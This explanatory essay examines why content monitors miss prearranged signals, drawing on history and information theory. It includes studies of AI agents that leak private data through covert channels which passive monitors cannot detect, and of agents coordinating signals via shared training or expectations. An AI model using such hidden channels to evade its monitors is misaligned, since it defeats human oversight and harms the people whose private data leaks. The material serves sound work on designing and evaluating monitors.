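# Why content monitors miss prearranged signals, and which monitoring designs can still catch them

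## How can a harmless sentence carry a hidden message?

A content monitor is a person or program that judges messages by what they say, such as a prison censor or a program that checks what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) write to each other. This method works when the words themselves are harmful, but it fails when the sender and receiver already share information that the monitor lacks, because an ordinary message can then have a second meaning that appears nowhere in its text.

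In April 1775, British troops in Boston were getting ready to march, and the colonists across the Charles River needed to know which way they would leave the city. Paul Revere recalled in *A Letter from Col. Paul Revere to the Corresponding Secretary* that he had agreed on a code the Sunday before with a Colonel Conant and some other gentlemen in Charlestown. Two lanterns in the steeple of the North Church would mean that the British were going by water, and one that they were going by land. On Tuesday night Revere asked a friend to make the signal, then crossed the river by boat and found that Conant's party had already seen it. A British warship, the Somerset, lay close to where he crossed. A sentry on her deck who looked up at the steeple would have seen the same signal as Conant, but without the code he would not have known what it meant.

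The friend in the steeple was the sender, Conant was the receiver, and the sentry was the monitor. The line of sight from the steeple to Conant was the monitored channel, meaning the path of messages that a monitor can see. Sunday's agreement was the shared context, which is whatever the sender and receiver have in common that the monitor lacks. A prearranged signal is a message, like the two lanterns, that looks ordinary but has a second meaning that comes from shared context. The arrangement may be explicit, as it was here, or just an expectation that both sides hold.

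### The prisoners' problem

The standard model of this situation comes from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who formulated it in 1983 and published it in 1984. Two accomplices are held in widely separated cells and can write to each other only through the warden's men. The warden suspects an escape plan, so he insists on reading every letter, but he lets the letters through because he hopes to pass off a forged or altered one as genuine. The prisoners accept his terms as long as they can check who wrote what, and they look for a way to plan the escape in letters that he reads in full. Simmons called this hidden means of communication a subliminal channel.

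In *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, Anderson retells the story with Alice and Bob as the prisoners and Willy as the warden, and with a harsher rule that sends both prisoners to solitary confinement if Willy sees anything encrypted. Simmons had arms control in mind. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, say, the number of missiles but not their location, and each side had to work out how the other's equipment might secretly send the forbidden facts. Anderson also borrows an assumption from cryptography, that the warden knows the method in use and lacks only the prisoners' secret. Designers of monitors should probably assume they are in the same position, like a sentry who knows that people use lantern codes but not what this one means.

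A passive monitor reads messages without changing them, though it may raise an alarm or block a whole message. An active monitor alters, delays or replaces messages before delivery, as American postal censors did in the Second World War when they rephrased telegrams. Simmons's warden was partly active, since he planned to forge messages, but *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) uses him as the model of a passive monitor when it applies the problem to AI agents. In its example, an assistant on someone's device can read private emails and health records, and it gives a routine task to a second agent in the cloud. A monitor at the edge of the device inspects every outgoing message but doesn't know which private record lay behind it. Pandey and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be unable to determine how much has leaked, even though it misses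 no messages.

Active monitors have more power, within limits. Anderson argues that the warden can close a hidden channel completely if his model of ordinary traffic is at least as good as the prisoners' and if the hidden part separates cleanly from the rest, so that he can overwrite it with noise. If the two don't separate cleanly, he may only be able to reduce how much gets through. In the lantern example, the same two lights are both the innocent sight and the signal, so the sentry's side could remove the signal only by changing what the steeple showed.

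### Ciphers, steganography and prearranged signals

A cipher makes a message unreadable, but the monitor can usually still tell that it is there. In Willy's prison, detecting it is enough to end the correspondence.

Steganography hides the fact that a message carries extra information. A writer can encode that information in word choices that don't change the meaning, such as which of two synonyms to use, so the message still reads normally. Anderson gives a related example from the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher apparently became so irritated by leaks of cabinet documents that she had the government's word processors programmed to encode a user's identity in the spacing between words. A leaked page would read like any other but could be traced to the minister who had leaked it.

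A prearranged signal adds nothing to the text for a monitor to find. One example is a July 1945 telegram, in *Department of the Army Files*, from George Harrison to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. Harrison was acting chairman of the Interim Committee, which advised the US government on the atomic bomb. He wrote, "Operated on this morning. Diagnosis not yet complete but results seem satisfactory," and added that Dr. Groves was pleased. An outsider would think a patient was recovering. But Stimson knew that the first bomb was due to be tested and that Groves was the general in charge of building it, and he took the message to President Truman at once.

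Stimson also noted in his diary that the information was "still in very general terms". Prearranged signals usually have this limit, because each one picks out one of a few possibilities that the receiver already has in mind. If a sender has *n* signals that the receiver can tell apart, each use carries at most log₂ *n* bits. The steeple could be dark, show one lantern or show two, so it could carry at most about 1.6 bits. The wording of a long letter can carry far more hidden information, including things the receiver never thought of.

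The wording method can carry more information but may be less safe. A sender who chooses words to fit a hidden message can disturb the statistics of the text, and a warden with a good enough model of normal letters may notice. Anderson describes the danger to Alice and Bob as Willy, the warden, having a better model of ordinary text than they do. A single prearranged signal does not disturb the statistics, provided that the sender might plausibly have sent the same message anyway.

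The boundaries between these methods are not sharp. A prearranged signal is itself steganography in the broad sense, because it also hides the existence of a message. Anderson's prisoners combine two methods, first enciphering their plan and then hiding the result in an innocent letter. A prearranged signal that people use repeatedly also starts to leave traces like those of the wording method. A monitor can detect that a phrase appears too often, or only on certain days, without knowing what it means.

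### Why the link between signal and meaning is arbitrary

The philosopher David Lewis explained in his book *Convention* (1969) how a signal comes to mean anything. He started from coordination problems, in which people gain by matching their actions, can match them in more than one way, and have no reason in the situation itself to prefer one way to another. Driving on the left or on the right is the familiar case. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, use the lanterns to show that signalling has the same structure. Sender and receiver each choose between two codes, and the payoffs (sender's first) look like this:

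| | Receiver takes two lanterns as "sea" | Receiver takes two lanterns as "land" |
|---|---|---|
| Sender hangs two for sea, one for land | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sender hangs two for land, one for sea | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching pairs are Nash equilibria, meaning neither side can do better by switching alone. The reversed code would have worked just as well for the colonists. They used the actual code only because each side expected the other to use it.

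The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives Lewis's full definition. A regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and everyone wants the whole group to conform as long as nearly everyone does. There must also be an alternative regularity, incompatible with the first, that they would have wanted everyone to follow if nearly everyone had been following it. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

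The clause about the rival regularity is the one that defeats the sentry. Say he has guessed that the lights are a signal and that they concern the route, but has no reason to favour either code. Before looking up he gives probability *p* to the sea route. Then he sees two lanterns:

P(sea | two lanterns) = ½*p* / (½*p* + ½(1 − *p*)) = *p*

An observer who doesn't know the code can't work out what the lanterns mean by seeing them more clearly. A more capable program would have the same problem, because the lanterns don't reveal which code was agreed on. Ten signals can be matched one-to-one with ten meanings in 3,628,800 ways. To narrow these down, the observer needs other evidence, such as the agreement itself, what the sender knew beforehand, or what the receiver does next.

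This argument depends on the codes being equally likely, and often they are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, and later Cailin O'Connor, treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends partly on how likely a given solution is to emerge. A monitor can use these likelihoods to guess what a signal means. If nine people in ten would settle on two lanterns for the sea, a sentry who began at even odds on the route can be 90% confident in the sea when he sees two. Unequal likelihoods also help people coordinate without communicating, because they can settle on a focal point, a choice that each expects the other to make.

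Lewis's conditions are also stricter than signalling requires. Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, as the members of an isolated society might with their only language. Honeybees go further. Lepore and Stone point out that a bee's waggle dance tells other bees where the nectar is, and that its link to the place is as arbitrary as any lantern code, yet the bees may simply be built to perform and read it. No expectations about one another need come into it. For a monitor, what counts is that sender and receiver match, however they came to do so, and there are four main ways:

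- Explicit agreement: Revere and Conant settled the lantern code on a Sunday and used it on the Tuesday.
- Common training: two copies of an AI model may react alike to a phrase because the same training shaped both, and a backdoor trigger, an input that switches a model to behaviour planted earlier, exploits a link of this kind on purpose.
- Common knowledge, in a looser sense than Lewis's: Stimson understood the medical telegram because he and Harrison both knew about the test and could count on each other to think of it.
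- A history of interaction: in Oberlin, Ohio, where Lewis grew up, the person who had placed a telephone call was the one to redial when the line dropped, and each call restored in this way gave people more reason to do the same next time.

### What an alarm is worth

A monitor that cannot decode a signal may still be able to score conversations for suspicion and pass the highest scorers to a human reader. If there are 1,000 innocent conversations and 10 that carry hidden signals, for example, the usefulness of this method depends on how the scores are distributed across the two groups.

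The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil explained it for medical diagnosis as the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. The 10 guilty and 1,000 innocent conversations here form 10,000 pairs of one guilty and one innocent conversation. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 puts 500 of those pairs in the wrong order, so on average a guilty conversation has 50 innocent ones ranked above it, which someone reading from the top would reach first.

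Recall at 1% false alarms is the share of guilty conversations a monitor flags when its threshold is set so that 1% of innocent conversations also raise an alarm. This fixes the number of false alarms the reader must check, which is 10 here. At 60% recall, the reader gets 16 alarms, 6 of them real. Even at 100% recall, half the alarms are false.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ completely on the second measure:

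| Detector | Where the ten guilty conversations rank | AUROC | Recall at 1% false alarms | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nine above every innocent one, the tenth below 500 of them | 0.95 | 90% | 19 alarms, 9 real |
| B | All ten just below the top 50 innocent ones | 0.95 | 0% | 10 alarms, none real |

*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) points out that AUROC stays the same however rare guilty cases are, so researchers can use it to compare results across models with different error rates. For the same reason, it doesn't show how many alarms will be false. If the 10 guilty conversations sat among 100,000 innocent ones, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 1,000 false alarms and at most 10 real ones, but the AUROC would be unchanged. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests that recall at a low false-alarm rate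 can matter more than AUROC when the stakes are high and monitoring is costly.

A monitor's AUROC does not determine how many cases it catches at a given false-alarm rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors that combine observable signals from an AI agent with readings of its internal activity. On one test set the AUROC was 0.957, but at a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%, the monitor caught only 64% of cases. On another the AUROC was lower, at 0.935, but the share caught was higher, at 72%. The share of alerts that are false also rises as attacks become rarer. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors for language-model agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. When its threshold was set to catch 80% of attacks and attacks made up 2% of cases, it raised about 12 false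 alerts for every true one. If only one case in a thousand is an attack, its expected precision is 0.4%, or one real attack in every 250 alerts.

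## Can a monitor that reads everything still be unable to tell?

A suspicion score can work only if the monitor can detect some difference between guilty and innocent conversations. A leak is a link between the messages and what the sender privately knew, but a passive monitor observes only the messages and how often each one occurs.

### The distance between normal and suspect messages

A widely used measure of how well hidden messages blend in comes from Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*. Alice is sending either ordinary letters, in which each possible letter *m* has probability P(*m*), or letters that carry hidden information, in which it has probability Q(*m*). The warden knows both sets of probabilities and has to decide from what he reads which kind of letter he is looking at. Cachin measures the distance between the two by their relative entropy:

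D(P‖Q) = Σ P(*m*) log₂ [P(*m*) / Q(*m*)]

The distance is zero only if each possible letter is as likely when Alice is hiding something as when she isn't. Any test the warden runs will then give each result equally often in both cases, so he does no better than guessing without opening the letters. Cachin calls such a system perfectly secure.

Reading more letters can help the warden if the distance is above zero, but not if it is zero. Suppose an innocent prisoner mentions the weather in half of his letters and a plotting one in 60% of them. The distance is then about 0.03 bits per letter. A single letter is very weak evidence. By Cachin's bound, a warden who judges on one letter and never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss at least 98% of plotters. But evidence builds up over independent letters. If the warden fixes his false-alarm rate and uses the best available test, his chance of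 missing a plotter eventually halves with every 34 further letters.

Anderson recommends a good model of ordinary traffic, which an active warden can use to decide what to overwrite. But even with a perfect model, a passive warden can't distinguish traffic that carries a signal from ordinary traffic when both have the same distribution.

Cachin warns that the result depends on what counts as normal. A message enciphered with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, looks exactly like random bits. By this measure it is perfectly secure if innocent messages are also random bits, but no real warden would let prisoners send each other random bits. To reach zero distance, a sender must match the traffic the monitor actually expects, which is hard to do exactly with ordinary prose.

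In Cachin's model, innocent letters are unrelated to the hidden message. But when an AI agent handles private records, the secret is part of the data it works from, so even its honest messages may reveal some of it. The monitor therefore has to determine how much the messages depend on the private data, which it can't do from message frequencies alone.

### Two senders with identical traffic

Pandey and colleagues show this with an example small enough to work out by hand. An agent reads an incident report and tells a second agent which of 16 equally likely routes to take. The first agent also knows a private yes-or-no fact, which is "yes" half the time whatever the route. Each message consists of the correct route and one spare bit that the task doesn't need. One version of the sender sets the spare bit by tossing a fair coin. The other sets it to 1 if the private fact is "yes" and 0 if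 "no".

Both versions send 32 different messages, each with probability 1/32. The difference is in how the spare bit lines up with the private fact:

| | Coin-tossing sender, bit 0 | Coin-tossing sender, bit 1 | Copying sender, bit 0 | Copying sender, bit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private fact is "no" | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Private fact is "yes" | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Total, which the monitor sees | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

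The usual measure of such a link is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity gives about another on average. For a private state *S* and a message *Z* it is

I(*S*;*Z*) = Σ p(*s*,*z*) log₂ [p(*s*,*z*) / (p(*s*) p(*z*))]

With the copying sender, only two combinations of the bits occur, each with probability 1/2. If the bits were unrelated, each combination would have probability 1/4. The ratio is 2 and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so the spare bit leaks one bit of information. With the coin-tossing sender, every ratio is 1, so the spare bit leaks nothing. The route carries another four bits, so the messages carry five bits about the sender's private state with the copying sender and four with the coin-tossing sender.

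The monitor still couldn't tell the two senders apart if it knew the true route of every incident, because both always report the route correctly. Watching the receiver wouldn't help either, because a receiver that acts on the spare bit does so half the time under either sender. Measuring task performance wouldn't reveal the leak, because performance is perfect in both cases.

This monitor is in one way worse off than the sentry in Boston harbour, who didn't know which lantern code the colonists had chosen. Even if the monitor can identify the exact code to suspect and work out what the spare bit would mean under it, it still can't tell whether the code is in use.

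### How much could be leaking?

The example is one case of a general result. Write *μ* for the distribution of private states and *β* for the distribution of messages, and suppose that the monitor knows both exactly. Pandey and colleagues prove that the possible values of the leak form an interval:

0 ≤ I(*S*;*Z*) ≤ G(*μ*,*β*)

Here G is the largest mutual information that any pairing of states with messages can produce while keeping both distributions fixed. In the table, the monitor knows the row and column totals, and the sender may fill in the cells in any way that matches those totals. Every value in the interval is possible. For example, a sender that copied the private fact into the spare bit in a random half of its messages, and set the bit by coin toss in the rest, would leak about 0.19 bits. Since the theorem assumes the monitor already knows both distributions exactly, collecting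 more messages of the same kind can't narrow the interval.

A monitor that also has information on how messages vary with the task can raise the lower limit on the total leak. If I_R is the information about the task that the messages have to carry, and C_R is the most they could reveal about everything else, the total leak lies between I_R and I_R + C_R. In the example, these limits are four and five bits, and one sender leaks four bits while the other leaks five. The two limits are equal only if, for each route, either nothing else in the private state varies or the sender has exactly one permitted message. A designer can rarely arrange the first condition, but restricted formats are meant to achieve the second.

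Two messages can leak more than twice as much as one. If the private fact is a fair coin toss and a one-bit message is 0 two-thirds of the time, one message can leak at most 0.459 bits. Two such messages, with two independent private facts, can leak up to 1.099 bits if the sender learns the facts one at a time, and up to 1.394 bits if it knows both before writing anything.

Repetition can help the monitor, though. To stay hidden over a long exchange, a sender has to reproduce the distribution of the whole sequence, which is harder than getting each message right separately. A diagnosis in someone's file doesn't change between messages, so a sender that copied it into the spare bit every time would always send the same bit. Ten flips of a fair coin all match only once in 512 attempts on average, so a monitor could notice this pattern without any private data, but it couldn't detect a one-time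 leak this way.

### What changes when the monitor knows the private fact

Now suppose an auditor receives the true private fact with each message, so it can check whether the spare bit matches. The copying sender's bit always matches and the coin-tossing sender's bit matches half the time, so a single mismatch proves that the sender isn't copying. If the two senders were equally likely to begin with, the auditor's best policy after one message-fact pair is to guess "copying" on a match and "coin-tossing" on a mismatch. That guess is always right when the sender is copying and right half the time when it is tossing a coin, so it is right 3/4 of the time overall.

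More pairs quickly make a leak easier to detect. An innocent sender has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten times in a row. How strongly such a run suggests a leak depends on how rare leaks are. If one sender in a thousand is leaking, ten matches out of ten mean the odds of a leak are roughly even, and twenty out of twenty raise the probability to 99.9%. A sender that copied the fact in only half of its messages would match three times in four, so the auditor would need a longer record to distinguish it from an innocent one.

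An auditor who doesn't know which private fact to check, and so has to search through all of them, needs more pairs than one who suspected a particular fact from the start. Suppose a record contains a thousand yes-or-no facts, each as unpredictable as a coin toss. Even if the sender is innocent, about one of those facts will match the spare bit ten times in a row by luck. Twenty matches in a row would be enough here, because luck would produce that for some fact in only about one in a thousand searches.

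The main practical difficulty is getting such pairs. Investigators of cheating at bridge can get them because a record of the deal shows what each player held. For an agent on someone's device, the private fact is what the system exists to protect, and giving it to an auditor means one more party knows it. Pandey and colleagues also require a trusted pairing, which network logs don't provide. If the auditor gets the pairing from the agent, a compromised agent can misreport the private fact. A tester can avoid both problems by writing artificial records, but this only shows how the agent behaves with those records.

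An auditor who has every message and every private record, and pairs them correctly, can still miss a signal. If the sender and receiver share a secret key with fresh random bits for every message, the receiver can read the private fact from the messages, while for anyone without the key the messages can be statistically unrelated to that fact. The auditor lacks the key, which is the shared context in this case, and so would find no matches to count.

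### How well did real monitors do?

Pandey and colleagues also tested monitors against a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model whose weights are public. They used 64 invented incident records, four for each of 16 routes. The model's instructions were to report two routing details, add a one-sentence summary, and not mention the record's administrative fields. They compared honest messages with those of a modified sender that leaked one bit about these fields. A receiver could recover that bit in all 8,192 test rounds. The modified sender's routing accuracy was 98.60%, compared with 98.90% for the honest sender.

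The table gives each monitor's AUROC against this sender and against a second one designed to match the honest distribution of messages much more closely. The second sender leaked the bit correctly in 97.72% of rounds.

| What the monitor used | Messages per decision | First leaking sender | Closely matched sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and length | 1 | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Patterns of characters | 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
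| How surprising the text was to the honest model | 1 | 0.496 | 0.495 |
| The suspected leaking rule | 1 | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| The suspected leaking rule | 16 | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| The code and the true private bit | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The three generic monitors did no better than chance. A team that tested only these would have found no sign of a leak, even though the sender was leaking in every round. The monitor that was given the suspected rule did somewhat better on one message, scoring close to 0.671, the theoretical maximum for any monitor without the private bit. Over 16 messages its small advantages added up, as we would expect from Cachin's result when the distance isn't zero.

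The monitor had an AUROC of 0.972 but still missed many leaks at the threshold the researchers had set. It flagged 36 of 64 groups of messages from the leaking sender and one of 64 honest groups. One false alarm is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate with any confidence.

The rule-aware monitor had something to find because the honest model sometimes named administrative values despite being told not to. It named at least one in 18.8% of its messages, compared with 61.1% when the researchers asked it to name them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same weakness in agents that coordinate across organisations. These agents routinely disclose private context they were told to withhold, for example when they pass on someone's availability or justify a decision.

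Pandey and colleagues prove that, for the first kind of leaking sender and in a simplified case where the private bit is evenly balanced, the change in message frequencies is proportional to how strongly honest messages already depend on the private bit. If that dependence were halved, a monitor would need roughly four times as many messages to detect the change. Designers have good reason to make honest agents more discreet, but doing so also removes the traces a monitor could use to recognise a dishonest one.

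Knowing the rule barely helped a monitor against the closely matched sender. The 95% interval for its score over 16 messages was 0.450 to 0.633, which includes the score expected from guessing. Only the monitor that had the true private bit still worked.

The evidence comes from one small model on one synthetic task, and the groups of 16 were separate exchanges, not turns in a conversation. Larger models write more varied text and may reveal less, so the scores could rise or fall with them. The monitors that used the model's probabilities could also calculate how likely each message was under all 64 possible records, which few real monitors could do. The theorems are more certain than the scores because they don't depend on the model.

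### Is a small leak a small harm?

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that a designer who keeps the possible leak small can still be left with more than a minor risk. This could be true even if, for example, at most one bit can get out of a private file that holds 10,000.

Schroeder de Witt starts from a problem that the computer scientist Butler Lampson posed in 1973. A customer gives confidential data to a service program whose owner must not see the data but receives a copy of the bill. The program could hide confidential data in the exact amount. Lampson advised removing such channels where possible and otherwise reducing how much they can carry. Ordinary software has no purpose of its own for a leftover channel, but Schroeder de Witt replaces the program and the owner with agents that reason about each other. If both can see that the most valuable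 fact in the file is whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, they don't need to use the channel to agree on what the signal is about, and one bit is enough to give the answer. Harrison's telegram to Stimson worked in much the same way, because both men already had the same question in mind.

In his account, a limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three conditions holds:

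- The sender is not strategic, so it doesn't choose what to leak for its effect.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared expectations they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available, meaning the number of bits it takes on average to convey that fact.

Schroeder de Witt considers the objection that this is only compression, with shared expectations serving as a codebook. He agrees that in one sense it is, and that the classical theory already allows for any code, but his point is about what the agents choose to send. That seems right. It doesn't change the mathematics of leakage, but it does challenge the habit of using the number of leaked bits to estimate damage.

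Researchers in quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, had already noticed the gap between how many bits leak and how much damage they do, and they have a way to measure it. They describe an adversary by a gain function, which gives the worth to him of each guess for each possible secret. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a system that reveals one randomly chosen password from a list of 1,000, each ten bits long. An adversary who wants the entire list becomes 1,024 times more likely to guess it, but his chance is still far too small to matter. If he needs only one password, from any user, the same 1,024-fold increase takes his chance from 1 in 1,024 to certainty.

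Their framework also shows when a leakage limit restrains a strategic sender. If gains are never negative, a channel that can carry only two different messages can at most double an adversary's expected gain, whichever fact the sender picks. Doubling leaves the chance of guessing a 128-bit key negligible, but it turns even odds on a single fact into certainty. Schroeder de Witt's argument is therefore strong when the secret is the answer to one question, but weak when using the secret takes many bits.

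The doubling limit fails when wrong guesses carry a penalty. Suppose one person in a thousand has a certain diagnosis, and a blackmailer gains one unit by threatening someone who has it and loses one by threatening someone who doesn't. Without information, his best choice is to threaten no one, so he gains nothing. With one reliable bit about each person, he gains from every real case, and this increase can't be expressed as a multiple because it starts from zero. Alvim and colleagues note that negative gains cause mathematical problems for ratios, and they use differences instead when gains stand for money.

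Schroeder de Witt says his argument differs from this work, whose models fix the adversary's gain function in advance, because his agents choose what to pursue. The difference is smaller than he suggests, because Alvim and colleagues also derive limits that hold for every gain function.

The three conditions also need tightening. A sender that isn't strategic can still reveal the harmful fact if its task depends on that fact. An honest assistant negotiating a loan will probably write differently for a customer who is close to default, even if it has no plan to leak anything. The first condition rules out deliberate targeting, but it doesn't make the leak a random sample of the file.

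The second condition is a matter of degree. If sender and receiver find eight questions equally prominent, a bare "yes" doesn't tell the receiver which one it answers, and naming the question takes three more bits. Agents with weaker shared expectations therefore need a larger channel. Schroeder de Witt ran no experiments, but he cites studies in which language models converged on the same choices in coordination games. He adds that agreement on a compatible scheme seems to depend on shared artefacts, repeated contact and common knowledge. This evidence makes it plausible that some pairs of agents meet the condition, but it doesn't show that any given pair does.

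Schroeder de Witt's third condition is too weak as stated. A fact with even odds has one bit of entropy. A channel that carries half a bit falls below that, yet it can let the receiver guess the fact correctly 89% of the time. Elsewhere in the note he gives a safer version, that the channel must carry almost no information about the sensitive fact. Rare facts need an even tighter limit, since a diagnosis that affects one person in a thousand has only about 0.011 bits of entropy. The limit also has to cover the whole exchange, because a hundred messages at 0.01 bits each could together carry one bit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that a counterparty can also draw inferences from patterns of refusal and concession over several rounds.

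Schroeder de Witt expects more capable AI to make the problem worse. He argues that better monitors improve detection and reduce capacity, but better agents get better at finding the one fact that matters and signalling it. He is right that capability doesn't help a passive monitor when messages with and without a signal have identical distributions, because no test can separate them. But some defences don't depend on the monitor being cleverer than the agents. Pandey and colleagues' restricted format limits how much any sender can leak, even one that shares a key with the receiver. A designer can also limit what the receiver can do with a leaked fact. If a diagnosis can hurt someone only through an insurer's refusal to cover them, requiring a person to justify each refusal from the permitted evidence can reduce the harm even when the diagnosis leaks.

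## How did censors, auctioneers and card referees deal with prearranged signals?

Besides reading messages, a monitor with enough authority can ban certain kinds, reword them, restrict their format, or find out the private facts behind them. Wartime censors, auction officials and bridge organisers tried all of these measures on people who had good reason to signal to each other.

### Wartime censorship

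During the Second World War, the US Office of Censorship examined international mail and cables and passed useful information to other agencies, according to the National Archives' *Holocaust-Era Assets*. Flyingpenguin's *Censorship is essential in wartime, and we are at war* quotes an official report of November 1945 in which the office's director, Byron Price, described its two tasks as collecting intelligence and depriving the enemy of information and goods. These tasks can conflict when a censor finds a suspicious letter, because stopping it protects the secret, but letting the correspondence continue may reveal who else is involved.

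The Office blocked some kinds of message without trying to judge them. According to Price's report, postal censors stopped international chess games, in which players mailed each other their moves on cards, because "the symbols might or might not be entirely innocent". US and Canadian censors began to target these games in 1943, according to Vice's *The Spy Who Checkmated Me*, and sometimes blotted out the board on a serviceman's card so that the game couldn't go on.

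A strong chess player could have checked the cards for illegal or senseless moves, but would have missed a signal made of good moves, since a position often allows several. A ban stops such a signal even if the censor never imagined the code. It also harms innocent players, and it may have prevented very little spying. Vice found hardly any evidence that spies had used chess, apart from tales such as a 1918 magazine story about an actress who sent French troop positions abroad as a chess problem.

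Popular histories of cryptography say the Office also banned flower orders that named the flowers or the delivery date. The evidence for this is weaker than for the chess ban, which appears in the Office's own report, but the reasoning is the same. Either detail could carry a signal, and an innocent customer could let the florist choose both.

Censors could also reword a message before passing it on. The best-known story about this, often retold from the historian David Kahn, is about British censors in the First World War. In the version in Futility Closet's *Followup* (2016), a cable from Sweden to New York read "Father is dead", and a censor changed "dead" to "deceased" on a hunch. The same censor soon handled a cable from New York to Sweden asking whether father was dead or deceased.

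This anecdote has no named sender, censor or date, and nobody in it finds out what the words meant, but its logic is sound. A grieving relative has no reason to ask which synonym the sender chose unless a code depends on it. The censor had only meant to disrupt a possible code, but his edit also led the receiver to reveal that there was one. He was lucky that the receiver asked through a channel he could read. He also risked sending a false signal without knowing it, because "deceased" might have had its own meaning in the code.

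His edit could remove only a signal that depended on wording. If the news of a father's death was itself the signal, "deceased" would have conveyed it just as well. Rewording Harrison's telegram about the patient would have failed for the same reason.

The case of Velvalee Dickinson, who owned a doll shop in New York, is much better documented, although the main account comes from the agency that caught her. In February 1942 censors gave the FBI a letter to someone in Buenos Aires, supposedly from a woman in Portland, Oregon. According to the FBI's *Velvalee Dickinson Doll Woman*, the letter mentioned fish nets, balloons and a "wonderful doll hospital" where the writer had left three "Old English dolls" for repair. FBI cryptographers thought the dolls were probably warships, the hospital a shipyard, and the fish nets the submarine nets that protected West Coast ports.

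That was an informed guess, since the same text would also fit other codes or a real interest in dolls. Better evidence came from a wrong address. Four more letters to the same person came back marked "Address Unknown", and the post office delivered them to the women whose names were on the envelopes. The women recognised details of their own lives, and signatures that looked like theirs, but they had not written the letters. (Accounts differ on which letter the censors caught. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Spy in the Doll Shop* says it was one in the name of a woman in Springfield, Ohio, which the FBI lists among those that came back.)

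Investigators could now compare the letters with private facts from the Navy, which a passive monitor lacks. One letter mentioned a Mr. Shaw who had been ill but would soon be back at work. The destroyer Shaw, which had lost its bow at Pearl Harbor, was then under repair and about to rejoin the fleet. Another letter described a German doll in a hula skirt that was in Seattle for repairs, and naval authorities confirmed that a ship damaged at Pearl Harbor had been in the Puget Sound yard at the time.

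The false names gave investigators another lead, because all four women whose returned letters the FBI examined had corresponded with Dickinson about dolls. She and her husband had been in the postmarked areas on the right dates, and four of the five letters had been typed on typewriters at their hotels. The FBI also traced about $13,000 in her safe deposit box to Japanese sources.

Dickinson pleaded guilty in July 1944 to violating the censorship laws, and prosecutors dropped the espionage charges. She then admitted typing the letters and said that the dolls stood for types of ship, but she claimed that her late husband had dealt with the Japanese naval attaché who supplied the code. She received the maximum sentence of ten years.

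The case doesn't show how many such letters censors usually caught. According to the FBI, censors stopped one of the five, and the other four came to light only because they were undeliverable. The FBI never learned why the address was wrong. If it had been correct, the women would not have seen the letters or reported them.

### Spectrum auctions

Between August 1996 and January 1997 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned 1,479 licences to use radio frequencies, three for each of 493 local markets in the United States. Bidding stayed open on every licence until a round passed with no new bids. After each round the FCC published all the bids and who had made them, so companies could also use their bids to send messages to rivals. They could save money by dividing the markets among themselves instead of bidding up the prices.

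*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how some bidders used the last digits of their bids to signal to rivals. USWest and McLeod were competing for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. In round 59, USWest bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod's bid of $287,000 had stood since round 24. McLeod could tell from the last three digits that the bid was about Rochester. It had to offer $345,000 to get Waterloo back. McLeod bid once more for Rochester, USWest repeated the tactic in another of McLeod's markets, and McLeod gave up Rochester.

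The two companies needed no secret agreement, because every bidder had the list of market numbers. The FCC had the list too and could read the signal as easily as McLeod could. The FCC's problem was that the bidding format let companies add a message to a bid for at most $999, when many bids were in the millions.

To find out how common this was, Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids. Their program looked for cases where a company was outbid by a rival and, just afterwards, outbid that rival in another market where it had shown no recent interest. It found 559 candidates from round 40 on. They examined these by hand, searched separately for market numbers in the final digits of bids, and confirmed 37 bouts of signalling, each possibly including several bids. They left out cases where a single bid without a market number had worked at once, since that could be coincidence, so they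 may have missed some of the most effective signals.

Only six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly, but those six won 476 licences, or about 40% of the spectrum on sale, weighted by population. They also paid less for many of them. The table gives average prices in dollars per resident of the market. The FCC had reserved the F licences for smaller companies, and competition for them was stronger.

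| Licences | Six signalling bidders | Other bidders |
|---|---|---|
| D and E, actual prices | $2.52 | $4.34 |
| D and E, adjusted for market differences | $3.06 | $4.41 |
| F, actual prices | $1.67 | $1.65 |
| F, adjusted for market differences | $1.23 | $1.47 |

After adjustment, the signalling bidders paid about 31% less for D and E licences and 16% less for F licences. (The paper gives 36% and 18% because it divides each gap by the midpoint of the two prices.)

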